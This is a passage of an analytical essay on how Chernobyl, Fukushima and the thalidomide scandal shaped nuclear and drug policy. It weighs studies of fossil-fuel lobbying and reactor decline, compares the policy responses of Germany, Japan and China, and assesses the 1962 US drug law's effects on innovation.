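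Negotiators could work this fast because the IAEA had existed since 1957, with a permanent staff in Vienna and both superpowers as members. It had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border releases in 1985. National experts turned these guidelines into draft treaties in under four weeks that summer. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was ready before the disaster. An equally quick AI treaty would need a similar body and similar guidelines to exist beforehand.

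The conventions also required very little of governments, which did not have to close reactors, change designs or let in inspectors. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have put whole nuclear programmes under international control. Countries did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994, and it relies on them reviewing each other's reports, without penalties for an unsafe reactor.

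Soviet engineers modified the remaining RBMKs, the type of reactor that had exploded, to correct design faults and make them shut down faster. The other three reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, and the last of them ran until 2000. Russia still operates eight RBMKs, according to *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026). In 1989, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, their counterpart to INPO.

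### Fossil-fuel interests after Chernobyl

The world's nuclear capacity kept rising after 1986, but more slowly. Makarin, Qian and Wang argue that fossil-fuel interests helped turn public fear of reactors into policy against them. Their paper is the most detailed attempt to test this idea, but the July 2024 version, apparently the latest, is marked preliminary.

They start with the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant, and estimate

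$$y_{it} = \beta\,\text{Post}_t + \Gamma X_{it} + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of operating reactors that country $i$ gained in year $t$. $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after Chernobyl and 0 before, $X_{it}$ represents controls such as income per person, $\gamma_i$ lets each country have its own average, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error term. The main estimate is $\beta$, the change in yearly reactor growth after Chernobyl.

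| Countries | Simplest version | Controlling for income | Allowing each country its own trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 others | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

The democracies are the countries that scored at least 8 out of 10 in 1985 on Polity IV, a standard index of political systems. They had 294 of the world's 363 reactors that year. In the simplest version, they account for the entire slowdown. With the controls, the other countries slow down too, but by much less. Several of those 19 countries had no reactors in 1986, and so no growth that could slow, which weakens the contrast as evidence. China, for example, connected its first reactor in 1991.

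Makarin and colleagues matched campaign donations from fossil-fuel companies to 37,203 votes and absences by members of the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. They compared each member's record when donations were higher and when they were lower. Before Chernobyl, higher donations were not associated with fewer pro-nuclear votes. Afterwards, they were associated with fewer such votes and more anti-nuclear ones. The change was largest on close votes and on 37 bills that directly affected nuclear development.

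On those 37 bills, however, members who received more money had been unusually pro-nuclear before the accident. Makarin and colleagues suggest that the companies had been courting supporters of nuclear power, but couldn't persuade them until Chernobyl made them more receptive. That is possible, but donations can result from a politician's views as well as change them, and the data can't fully separate the two.

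Fossil-fuel companies also increased their donations relative to firms in other industries, by an estimated 40.5% in the 1986 election cycle and 48.9% over the following decade. The 1986 increase came from more companies donating, since those that gave anything did not give detectably more. Donations rose by 145.5% after Fukushima, but this is weak evidence of a response to the accident, because the Supreme Court had loosened the rules on corporate political spending in 2010 and the industry was also fighting climate legislation in those years.

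The newspaper evidence covers the three best-selling dailies in each state for several months before and after the accident. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising afterwards, probably because they book space well in advance. But the papers that already relied more on fossil-fuel advertising then printed more anti-nuclear articles. Twice the fossil-fuel share of advertising was associated with about 20% more of these articles. Editors may have been protecting their revenue, or these papers may have served coal and oil regions where readers welcomed bad news about a competing industry.

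The British evidence is cleaner because trade unions openly sponsored Labour members of parliament (MPs), so we know which MPs had ties to the miners. Margaret Thatcher's government had defeated the miners' strike a year before Chernobyl and saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on miners. After the accident, MPs sponsored by a mining union gave 0.128 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than other MPs, after adjusting for earlier differences. This gap is large, since the average MP gave only 0.021.

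MPs backed by other unions showed no similar change. The miners' MPs also didn't start speaking more about hospitals or clean water, so general concern for public safety probably doesn't explain the change. However, their anti-nuclear speeches did not increase until 1987, as a general election approached. From 1983 to 1989, 43% of anti-nuclear speeches mentioned coal and only 10% mentioned Chernobyl. The accident seems to have given these MPs a new argument for a position they already held.

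Some fossil-fuel interests probably exploited Chernobyl, but it is much less clear that they prevented many reactors. American utilities had not ordered a reactor in eight years, so there were no new projects for Congress to stop. The British parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, and the government approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, in March 1987.

### Were 389 more reactors on the way?

Makarin and colleagues estimate that Chernobyl reduced the number of nuclear plants worldwide by 389. They multiply the fall in yearly growth by the number of countries and the number of years since the accident:

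$$0.301 \times 34 \times 38 \approx 389.$$

They then use satellite data from 2001 to 2020 to measure how much cleaner the air became near a nuclear plant after it opened. From this they estimate that each plant adds about 816,000 years of life, and that the plants never built represent a loss of 318 million life-years worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in the United Kingdom.

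Makarin and colleagues warn that this estimate "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data begin 15 years after Chernobyl, and a new reactor might have replaced more or less coal in the 1980s than it does now. They also could not put a value on the meltdowns that a smaller fleet may have avoided, so they do not claim that the slowdown did more harm than good. (It had some safety costs too, because democracies kept older reactors running for longer.)

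Multiplying the pollution estimate by 389 probably also counts some of the benefit more than once. The estimate is for a whole plant, but the 389 are reactors, and plants often have several. France, for example, has 57 reactors at 19 plants.

The count of 389 depends heavily on how the regression is specified. The same multiplication gives 882 missing reactors, twice the number operating worldwide, when the regression controls for income, and 787 when each country has its own trend. The estimate is unstable partly because there are no unaffected countries to compare against, so the coefficient $\beta$ includes the effects of everything else that changed around 1986, such as the collapse in oil prices and the end of earlier reactor orders.

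The timing suggests the orders mattered a great deal. Reactor construction starts worldwide peaked at 44 in 1976, according to BMK, the Austrian climate ministry. Given the usual construction time, the number of reactors starting up each year should have peaked around 1984 and then fallen even without an accident. The actual number was 33 in 1985, the year before Chernobyl. The number of unfinished reactors was also falling, from a peak of 233 to 120 by the end of 1987, according to the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, as republished by Le Scienze Web News.

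The break that Makarin and colleagues find comes immediately after Chernobyl, too early for a loss of new projects to explain it. It must instead come from closures, trouble at plants already under construction, or a shortage of earlier orders. An earlier version of the work, Qian (2023), attributed the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Chernobyl could well have caused such delays, but they reduce the number of reactors eventually built only if owners abandon the projects.

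People in the industry were describing these older problems at the time. A year after the accident, Char and Csik (1987) wrote in *Nuclear power development*, a history for the IAEA's bulletin, that faults in early plants had raised costs and lengthened construction, and that some utilities had been unable to manage nuclear projects. Two years later, the IAEA (1989) noted that electricity use in industrialised countries had grown more slowly for a decade or more, leading utilities to cancel or delay planned capacity. An IAEA retrospective (1996) also dated the slowdown to the previous two decades, so it began in the mid-1970s.

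The American and British figures are particularly hard to accept. Makarin and colleagues simply extrapolate earlier growth to get 173 missing reactors in the United States and 40 in Britain. Building the American reactors would have required a revival in orders. Britain's total fell partly because it was retiring small reactors built in the 1950s and 1960s, and one large modern reactor can replace several of those.

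Chernobyl did end some programmes. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, and their government then closed the country's plants and stopped work on new ones. In other countries the accident must have made it harder to win support for a revival, even if cheap gas would have been a strong competitor anyway. But the collapse in orders during the 1970s would by itself have produced most of the flattening in the late 1980s. Nobody has properly measured how much Chernobyl added. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of earlier statistical studies of the question.

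Japan, a democracy, connected 15 new reactors in the 1990s. *Comparing electricity transitions* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2016) finds that Chernobyl strengthened opposition in both Japan and West Germany but had no practical effect on the reactors they were connecting. Both governments told their citizens that bad Soviet design had caused the accident. Governments could not make that argument after Fukushima, because the reactors there were of an American design and stood in a rich democracy.

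### Germany: an exit agreed nine years earlier

On 11 March 2011, Germany, Japan and China were all planning to produce more nuclear power than their existing policies or reactors would have allowed. All three halted those plans within months, but then adopted different policies.

| | Germany | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in 2010 | Run existing reactors 8 to 14 years longer | Raise nuclear power to 53% of electricity by 2030 | Ten construction starts that year |
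| First response | Eight reactors offline within days | Reactors stayed shut after inspections | No new approvals |
| Position in late 2026 | No reactors operating | 15 reactors restarted | 64 operable, 37 under construction |

Germany had already decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. The Green party had wanted this since it entered parliament in 1983, and in 1998 it joined a coalition government with the larger Social Democratic Party (SPD), which had long-standing ties to the coal industry. Cherp and colleagues explain that, with electricity demand stagnant and prices falling, coal and nuclear power could not both expand, especially if wind and solar were growing too. Closing reactors therefore suited the coal industry as well as the Greens.

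Few companies other than the utilities that owned the reactors had a strong reason to resist. Germany had not opened a new reactor since 1989, and Siemens, which had helped build all of them, sold its reactor business in 2001. The 2002 law banned new reactors and limited existing ones to an average life of 32 years. Coal companies then made their largest investment in power plants since post-war reconstruction.

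In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government gave seven reactors another 8 years and the other ten another 14. Then came Fukushima. About 250,000 people joined protests across Germany, and Merkel suspended the extensions almost at once. On 27 March her party lost control of the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, and the Greens took over its leadership. By the summer parliament had restored a complete exit by 2022. (The last three reactors actually closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.)

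The size of Fukushima's effect depends on whether the 2010 extension would otherwise have lasted. The exit removed $7 \times 8 + 10 \times 14 = 196$ reactor-years of operation compared with that plan, but it changed almost nothing compared with the 2002 law, since even the sudden closures of 2011 fit the earlier schedule. The extension had been law for only three months when the tsunami struck, and another coalition of the SPD and the Greens might have repealed it. Fukushima settled the argument and led a conservative government to accept an exit designed by its opponents.

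Germany's nuclear phase-out did more harm through air pollution from coal plants than it was likely to prevent by avoiding nuclear accidents. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much each German power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost power. The working paper estimated the cost at $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by local air pollution.

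When Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) published the study in a journal, they used data up to 2019 and lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. This later range is the better one to quote, and it does not change their conclusion that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the exit did more good than harm. But the estimate compares the exit with keeping the reactors running. If Germany would have closed them under its 2002 schedule anyway, the cost comes from a decision it made before Fukushima.

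In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the exit from nuclear power. Deschenes (2022) offers several reasons in *Out of phase*, including the country's long anti-nuclear tradition. He also points out that people can picture a nuclear accident, and many Germans remembered being afraid after Chernobyl. Deaths from air pollution are less visible and much harder to connect to a particular power station, which protected coal from the kind of public reaction that reactors faced.

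### Japan: a longer shutdown without an exit

Japan lost far more nuclear power than Germany in the first few years after Fukushima, without passing a law to abolish it. Japanese reactors have to stop for an inspection roughly every 13 months, and after the accident local leaders would not agree to restart them. By May 2012 the whole fleet was idle. Two reactors restarted that summer and ran for about a year, after which Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015.

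During this period, Japan came close to deciding to phase out nuclear power. A centre-left government proposed in 2012 to do so during the 2030s, but that December it lost an election to the Liberal Democratic Party, which had supported the industry for decades. Meanwhile, a new regulator had begun work on stricter earthquake and tsunami rules. By 2015 the government aimed for nuclear power to supply 20–22% of electricity in 2030, less than half the 53% planned in 2010. Meeting that goal still required most of the surviving reactors to restart.

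Public opposition to nuclear power was strong in both Germany and Japan, so it does not explain why only Germany phased it out. Cherp and colleagues put more weight on energy security. Germany could burn more of its own coal and trade electricity with its neighbours. Japan had almost no fuel of its own and no power lines to other countries, and its domestic grid was split into ten largely isolated parts. Nuclear power made up three-quarters of the electricity Japan generated from sources it counted as domestic.

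Japan's nuclear industry also had more supporters. It employed about 80,000 people in 2010, in a market of around 10,000 companies, and its manufacturers were still building reactors and selling them abroad. Japan had no domestic coal industry that stood to gain from closing nuclear plants, and wind power was still too small to have much political influence. The comparison suggests that a powerful industry matters most when the country lacks an easy replacement for the industry's product.

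Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that idle reactors also led to deaths in Japan, according to Jarvis and colleagues. Electricity became more expensive, so people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. These deaths were even less likely than deaths from coal smoke to appear in news coverage of Fukushima.

### China: a pause for approvals, with construction continuing

Five days after the tsunami, China stopped approving new nuclear plants and ordered safety inspections of existing ones. It did not abandon the reactors it was already building. In October 2012 the government started approving plants again, but only if they met the latest safety standards and, for the time being, only on the coast.

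The pause slowed China's reactor construction but did not end it. China began building ten reactors in 2010 but only six in 2015, according to *The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2016* (2016). A count of working reactors would have hidden this slowdown, because eight Chinese reactors started up in 2015, all of them begun before Fukushima.

Electricity demand explains much of the difference between China and Germany. Jessica Jewell, one of Cherp's co-authors, told Options (2017), the magazine of a research institute near Vienna, that China could not be expected to copy the German exit while its demand was growing fast. Coal and nuclear power competed in Germany because demand was stagnant, while China needed more of both. No opposition party in China could campaign against the government's plans. The state also owned the companies that built and ran the reactors, and it wanted to master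 the technology and sell it abroad.

By September 2026 China had 64 operable reactors and 37 more under construction, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). Nuclear power supplied only about 5% of the country's electricity in 2025, so the programme has a lot of room to grow.

### How far countries had reversed course by late 2026

In 2026 Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world. This brought the number of restarts in Japan to 15, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). Another 10 reactors were awaiting approval in April, Isachenkov reported. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. It still has no settled plan for its nuclear waste (Yamaguchi, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear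 plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans*, 2026).

The Japanese government now wants new reactors as well as old ones. In June 2026 it released a draft target of replacing two to five reactors by the 2040s. This was its first numerical target for building reactors since Fukushima, according to News On Japan's *Japan to Replace Up to Five Nuclear Reactors by 2040s*.

Energy security is again the main reason for the change. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made European governments worry about their gas supplies, and the war in the Middle East that began in 2026 added to those worries. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called Europe's turn away from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". South Korea paused its planned phase-out, and in 2025 Belgium repealed the law that required its reactors to close.

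New policies have had a limited effect on the number of working reactors so far. Belgium still shut three the same year it repealed the law, and Taiwan shut its last one. The world had 404 operating reactors at the start of 2026, 34 fewer than at the peak in 2002, according to an article by an anti-nuclear campaigner in RenewEconomy. Total output nevertheless reached a record in 2025. Nine of the eleven reactors on which construction began that year are in China, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that 94% of the reactors begun in the past decade were Chinese or Russian designs.

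Germany has not joined the revival. Chancellor Friedrich Merz regrets the exit but calls it "irreversible", because the companies that own the closed plants told him demolition had gone too far. Japanese utilities had kept many idle reactors in a condition to restart, so a change of policy could bring them back even after more than a decade. Spain still plans to close its seven reactors between 2027 and 2035, a decision that will be much easier to reverse before dismantling starts.

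## Thalidomide: how a scandal carried a stalled bill into law

Thalidomide injured roughly 10,000 babies worldwide but fewer than 20 in the United States, yet the United States passed the strictest drug law of any country that reacted to it. West Germany, where Grünenthal had developed the drug, did not require companies to prove that new medicines worked until 1976. The nuclear accidents showed the same mismatch between the harm a country suffered and how its government responded. The main reason in this case is that by 1962 the United States already had a regulator that vetted new drugs, and a senator had a drug bill that had stalled.

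### Tracing the injuries to one drug

Doctors recorded the first isolated thalidomide case in 1956. About 3,000 more emerged gradually around the world over the next five years, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Companies sold the drug in 46 countries under different names, such as Contergan in Germany and Distaval in Britain, so two mothers in different countries could have taken the same drug without knowing it. The companies advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a review of how the drug causes birth defects.

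The first warning came in 1960, when doctors began to report nerve damage in adults who had taken thalidomide for months. These patients had odd sensations that started in the feet and spread to the hands. The drug continued to be sold despite the reports.

In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, sent questionnaires to the parents of malformed babies and to their doctors. About 20% of the mothers mentioned thalidomide. When he asked about it by name, half reported taking it, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Naming the drug could have produced false memories, but William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, had independently come to suspect it too. Lenz reported his suspicion to Grünenthal, the drug's manufacturer, on 15 November and to a meeting of paediatricians five days later. The company withdrew the drug before the end of November.

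The kind of injury made this possible. Babies whose hands or feet grow almost directly from the body are normally so rare that a few in one hospital need an explanation. If thalidomide had instead caused 10,000 extra heart attacks among elderly people, doctors would probably have missed them among the heart attacks they already expected. Merck's arthritis drug Vioxx did raise the risk of heart attacks, and it took clinical trials to establish this before the company withdrew it in 2004. Once Lenz had connected thalidomide to the injuries, it was hard to dispute who was responsible, because a single chemical had caused them and everyone knew which company had developed it.

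### Kelsey's refusal and the American tablets

The William S. Merrell Company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1960 to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a recently hired medical officer. She found more anecdotes in it than clinical evidence and declared it incomplete, which kept the drug off the market without a formal rejection. She had also noticed the reports of nerve damage, and she asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She was still waiting for satisfactory data when the news arrived from Germany.

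Charles Hooper and David Henderson dispute this heroic version in a winter 2024–25 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. They repeat a former colleague's story that Kelsey had lost part of the file and kept asking for more information to hide it. The story is second-hand, and it places the colleague and Kelsey together at a drug company after her career at the FDA, which she did not leave until 2005, when she was 90. Hooper and Henderson are more convincing when they point out that the FDA learned about the birth defects at the same time as the public. Kelsey had good reasons to doubt the evidence, but she did not know what the drug did to a foetus.

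Her refusal kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but doctors could still give it to patients because the 1938 law exempted drugs under investigation. Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental, record who took it, or check on them afterwards.

As a result, even the basic numbers are uncertain. The Arizona State University article that describes Lenz's questionnaires gives at least 207 pregnant patients, while *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?* (1977), by the political scientist David Seidman, gives 624. The FDA counts 17 injured babies. Seidman counts ten, but he includes only those whose mothers got the drug from American sources and took it in the first three months of pregnancy.

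### A bill about prices

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 as chairman of a subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly. He believed that patients paid too much and that extravagant advertising misled them. His proposals included much shorter patents, limits on marketing, and a requirement to prove that drugs worked. By the summer of 1962 his bill was losing momentum, and President John F. Kennedy opposed it.

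That July, Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide. He knew about the European cases from the work of Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who was convinced that the American system would have approved the drug. Reporters could now write about a dangerous drug, a civil servant who had resisted it, and millions of tablets already in the country. Kennedy warned Americans at a press conference that they might have the drug in their medicine cabinets. Within weeks he went from opposing Kefauver's bill to complaining that it was too weak. Both houses passed it unanimously on 2 October, and Kennedy signed it eight days later, according to the FDA's anniversary history, *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

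By then, Congress had removed most of the bill's measures to increase price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. It had also added provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent another disaster like thalidomide.

The resulting Kefauver–Harris Amendments required companies to show, through "adequate and well-controlled" studies, that a drug worked before they could sell it. Companies now needed explicit approval, whereas before they could start selling if the FDA failed to answer in time. They had to submit a plan before they tested a drug on people, get the patients' consent, and report serious side effects once the drug was on sale. The FDA took control of prescription-drug advertising and had to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 were effective.

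Before most Americans had heard of thalidomide, Kefauver already wanted to require proof of efficacy, and the scandal brought the votes to pass that rule. Dropping the pricing measures probably helped too, since they were the most direct threat to the industry's profits. Kingdon's concept of a policy window fits the episode well, although Congress cut parts of the proposal before passing it.

It is easier here than in the nuclear cases to tell what would have happened without the scandal. A bill that lacked support and faced a hostile president passed without an opposing vote about three months after the story broke. A later Congress might have passed some reform anyway, but there was no sign in early 1962 that reform was close.

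### The poisonous elixir of 1937

The law that Kelsey relied on had passed in much the same way. In 1937 an American company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in the poisonous solvent diethylene glycol and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995). Companies did not have to test a medicine for toxicity before selling it, and the government could act only because the word "elixir" was misleading. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, the company would have committed no crime if it had called the product a "solution".

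A reform bill was already stalled in Congress, where the Senate had held hearings as early as December 1933. The Secretary of Agriculture wrote a report that presented the deaths as avoidable and set out principles for a new law. Congress redrafted the bill, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it eight months after the first deaths.

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), which examines this case, Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin observe that scholars now routinely explain new regulation by a preceding crisis, tragedy or scandal. This "tragedy narrative" rivals capture theory, which holds that industries get the regulation that suits them. The history of the 1962 law is consistent with both, since public anger explains why Congress voted when it did but not why the pricing measures disappeared.

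The disasters of 1937 and 1962 also exposed specific gaps in the law while a bill was already before Congress. The first exposed the lack of any safety test, and the second exposed the lack of supervision over experiments on patients. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a tragedy leads to a statute most easily when legislators can amend a bill they already have.

### Would the new law have stopped thalidomide?

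Hooper and Henderson argue that the 1962 law was almost irrelevant to the disaster that led to it. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, so an efficacy rule would not have blocked it, and the FDA already had the power to reject unsafe drugs. They quote the drug researchers William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who wrote in 2007 that the amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. Standard animal tests could have missed the danger because, as *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) also points out, the drug does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice. Kennedy and Edwards add that the trials of the time might have been too small to reveal such a rare effect.

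The American figures allow a rough check on the last point. Between 10 and 17 injured babies among 20,000 patients is a rate $p$ of between 1 in 2,000 and about 1 in 1,200. The chance of seeing at least one case in a trial of $n$ patients is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a trial of 1,000 patients this comes to between 39% and 57%, so Kennedy and Edwards are right that an ordinary trial could easily have missed the problem. But the effect was rare only because few of the patients were pregnant. Among the pregnant women, even the lowest estimate is 1.6% (10 cases in 624). At that rate, a trial that followed 100 pregnant women, the group Kelsey had asked for data on, would have had about an 80% chance of including an injured baby.

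The law also addressed what had happened in the United States better than its critics acknowledge. American women received thalidomide through an experiment that nobody supervised. The new rules would have required Merrell to describe its earlier tests, name qualified investigators, keep records and report results as they came in. A smaller trial would have exposed fewer women, and proper records would have given doctors a better chance of connecting the injuries to the drug. Ending automatic approval also mattered, because the next reviewer might not be as stubborn as Kelsey.

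The critics are right that the efficacy rule had nothing to do with thalidomide's dangers. They also blame that rule for most of the harm they say the law caused.

### Fewer new drugs

American companies introduced far fewer new medicines after the law passed. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many they would have introduced without it. He built a statistical model with three variables, using data from 1948 to 1962. The most important variable was the size of the prescription-drug market two years earlier, on the theory that a larger market leads companies to invest in more research. For the years after the law, the model predicted 41 new chemical entities (drugs whose active compound nobody had sold before) a year. The actual average was 16, or 61% fewer, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a guide by critics of the agency.

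The loss would not matter if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman looked for evidence that they were. If advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned from experience. He found little sign of this. Expert ratings suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law. He estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $300–400 million from having fewer drugs and less information, plus about $50 million from weaker competition. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) compares the net loss to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

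The weakness of this method is that it attributes to the law every change after 1962 that the model's variables don't account for. The FDA replied that the decline had begun earlier and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Its officials later suggested that researchers had already made the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Another economist, Stanley Lebergott, argued that thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, and would have reduced the number of new drugs even if the FDA's entire staff "had gone fishing". Lebergott's point weakens the case against the law, but not the case that thalidomide slowed drug development, because both the law and the caution would have resulted from the disaster.

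Another reason for care is that the number of new drugs fell sharply in 1963, too soon for companies to have run out of research projects. The FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to about 27 months after 1967. If approval takes 20 months longer by the end of a five-year period, about a third of the drugs due in that period will arrive after it ends. This delay could explain roughly half of the drop from 233 new drugs in 1957–61 to 93 in 1962–66, but not why only 76 appeared in the next five years, when the delay had mostly stopped growing.

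### Britain as the control

A comparison with Britain addresses several of these objections. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas used the British industry to estimate what would have happened without the American law. Britain also had thalidomide victims, and its researchers could draw on the same science. It introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. The table shows the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in each country per million dollars of research spending, in 1963 prices.

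| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have followed the British one, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Grabowski and colleagues estimate this more formally with

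$$\log(N_t/E_t) = a_0 + a_1 D_t + \text{trend}_t,$$

where $N_t$ is the number of new drugs in year $t$, $E_t$ is research spending about five years earlier, and $D_t$ is 0 until 1961 and 1 afterwards. They set the trend after 1960 equal to the decline in Britain. The estimate of $a_1$ is −0.85, which means that the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by $e^{0.85} \approx 2.3$. Other versions put the figure as low as 1.8. By this reckoning, regulation accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost, which is a large effect but a good deal less than Peltzman's model implies.

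Grabowski and colleagues chose assumptions that would tend to understate the law's effect. For example, British companies also wanted to sell drugs in America, so the American rules probably raised their costs too. But the researchers had only two years of British data from before 1962, a thin baseline. British productivity more than halved in the early 1970s, around the time Britain brought in its own efficacy rule, as one would expect if such rules are expensive.

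How much patients lost depends on which drugs they had to do without. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from their government's caution. He later estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Other drugs of the same type did prove valuable, and the FDA was slow to approve them for heart patients.

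The FDA had a reason to be slow. Alexander Schmidt, its commissioner in the mid-1970s, said he could not find one congressional hearing in the agency's history about a failure to approve a drug. Parents can testify about a child injured by an approved drug, but families seldom know when a relative has died for lack of an unapproved one. Wardell's evidence still had some influence. Seidman recounts that after the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, its managers accepted that there was a problem and began to remove the bottlenecks.

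### Large firms and small ones

The law also changed which companies developed new drugs. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), compared innovation across three five-year periods, measuring it by the sales of new drugs in their first three years on the market.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
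| Four largest firms' share of innovation | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

Some of the fall in the number of firms is to be expected when the number of drugs falls from 233 to 76. The doubling of the largest firms' share of innovation is stronger evidence of consolidation, although a few successful products could have a big effect on that share in a single five-year period. The largest firms' share of total sales hardly changed, so the consolidation was in research and had not yet spread to the wider market.

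Applications to the FDA became a much larger fixed cost, which favoured companies with high sales. Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a product in 1938, 430 for one in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Its 1962 application for a contraceptive already ran to 12,370 pages, which suggests that the law signed that October did not cause all the growth. Multinational companies could also begin testing in countries with looser rules. Fifteen large American firms did nearly all their first human tests at home before 1966, but by 1974 they started about half abroad.

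*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) provides stronger evidence, again with British trends as the control. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating" losses in research productivity because of FDA regulation. The largest companies had only moderate losses, which were apparently outweighed by the sales they gained from weaker competition. This was a strange result for a bill that began in an antitrust subcommittee, and it suggests that strict safety rules don't necessarily hurt the biggest companies, in drugs or in AI.

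### A second disaster?

Hooper and Henderson call the 1962 law a second thalidomide disaster, worse than the first. They suggest that Americans may still have about 60% fewer good new drugs than they would without the law. They also note that the cost of developing each approved drug, adjusted for inflation, rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s. Neither figure isolates the effect of the law. The 60% comes from Peltzman's estimate for the 1960s, which was probably too high even then. A one-time change in the rules can't by itself explain costs that kept growing by 7.5% a year for decades. Regulators must have kept tightening the rules, or something else must have pushed costs up.

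Defenders of the law credit it with making the controlled clinical trial the normal way to test a medicine. The historians Jeremy Greene and Scott Podolsky agree, as does Carpenter in *Reputation and Power*, his 2010 history of the FDA. Before 1962, companies often relied on testimonials from doctors. But a doctor who sees a patient improve after taking a drug cannot tell whether the patient would have improved anyway. This also weakens Peltzman's evidence, because his sales test assumes that doctors eventually find out which drugs work.

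Hooper and Henderson answer that doctors already manage without the proof the FDA requires. More than a fifth of outpatient prescriptions are for uses it has not approved. But those drugs have been through trials for at least one use, and doctors often learn about the others from further trials. The FDA's review of older drugs also found more useless products than Peltzman's figures would suggest. By 1984 it had judged about three in ten ineffective, although many were mixtures or variants rather than new compounds.

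Judging the law's benefits, like judging its harms, requires asking what would have happened without it. Researchers were running controlled trials before 1962, and other rich countries later required proof of efficacy, partly following the American example. The law probably made good trials common years earlier and reduced the number of new drugs in the meantime. Nobody has put a convincing value on the knowledge from those trials, so the claim that the law did more harm than good remains unproven.

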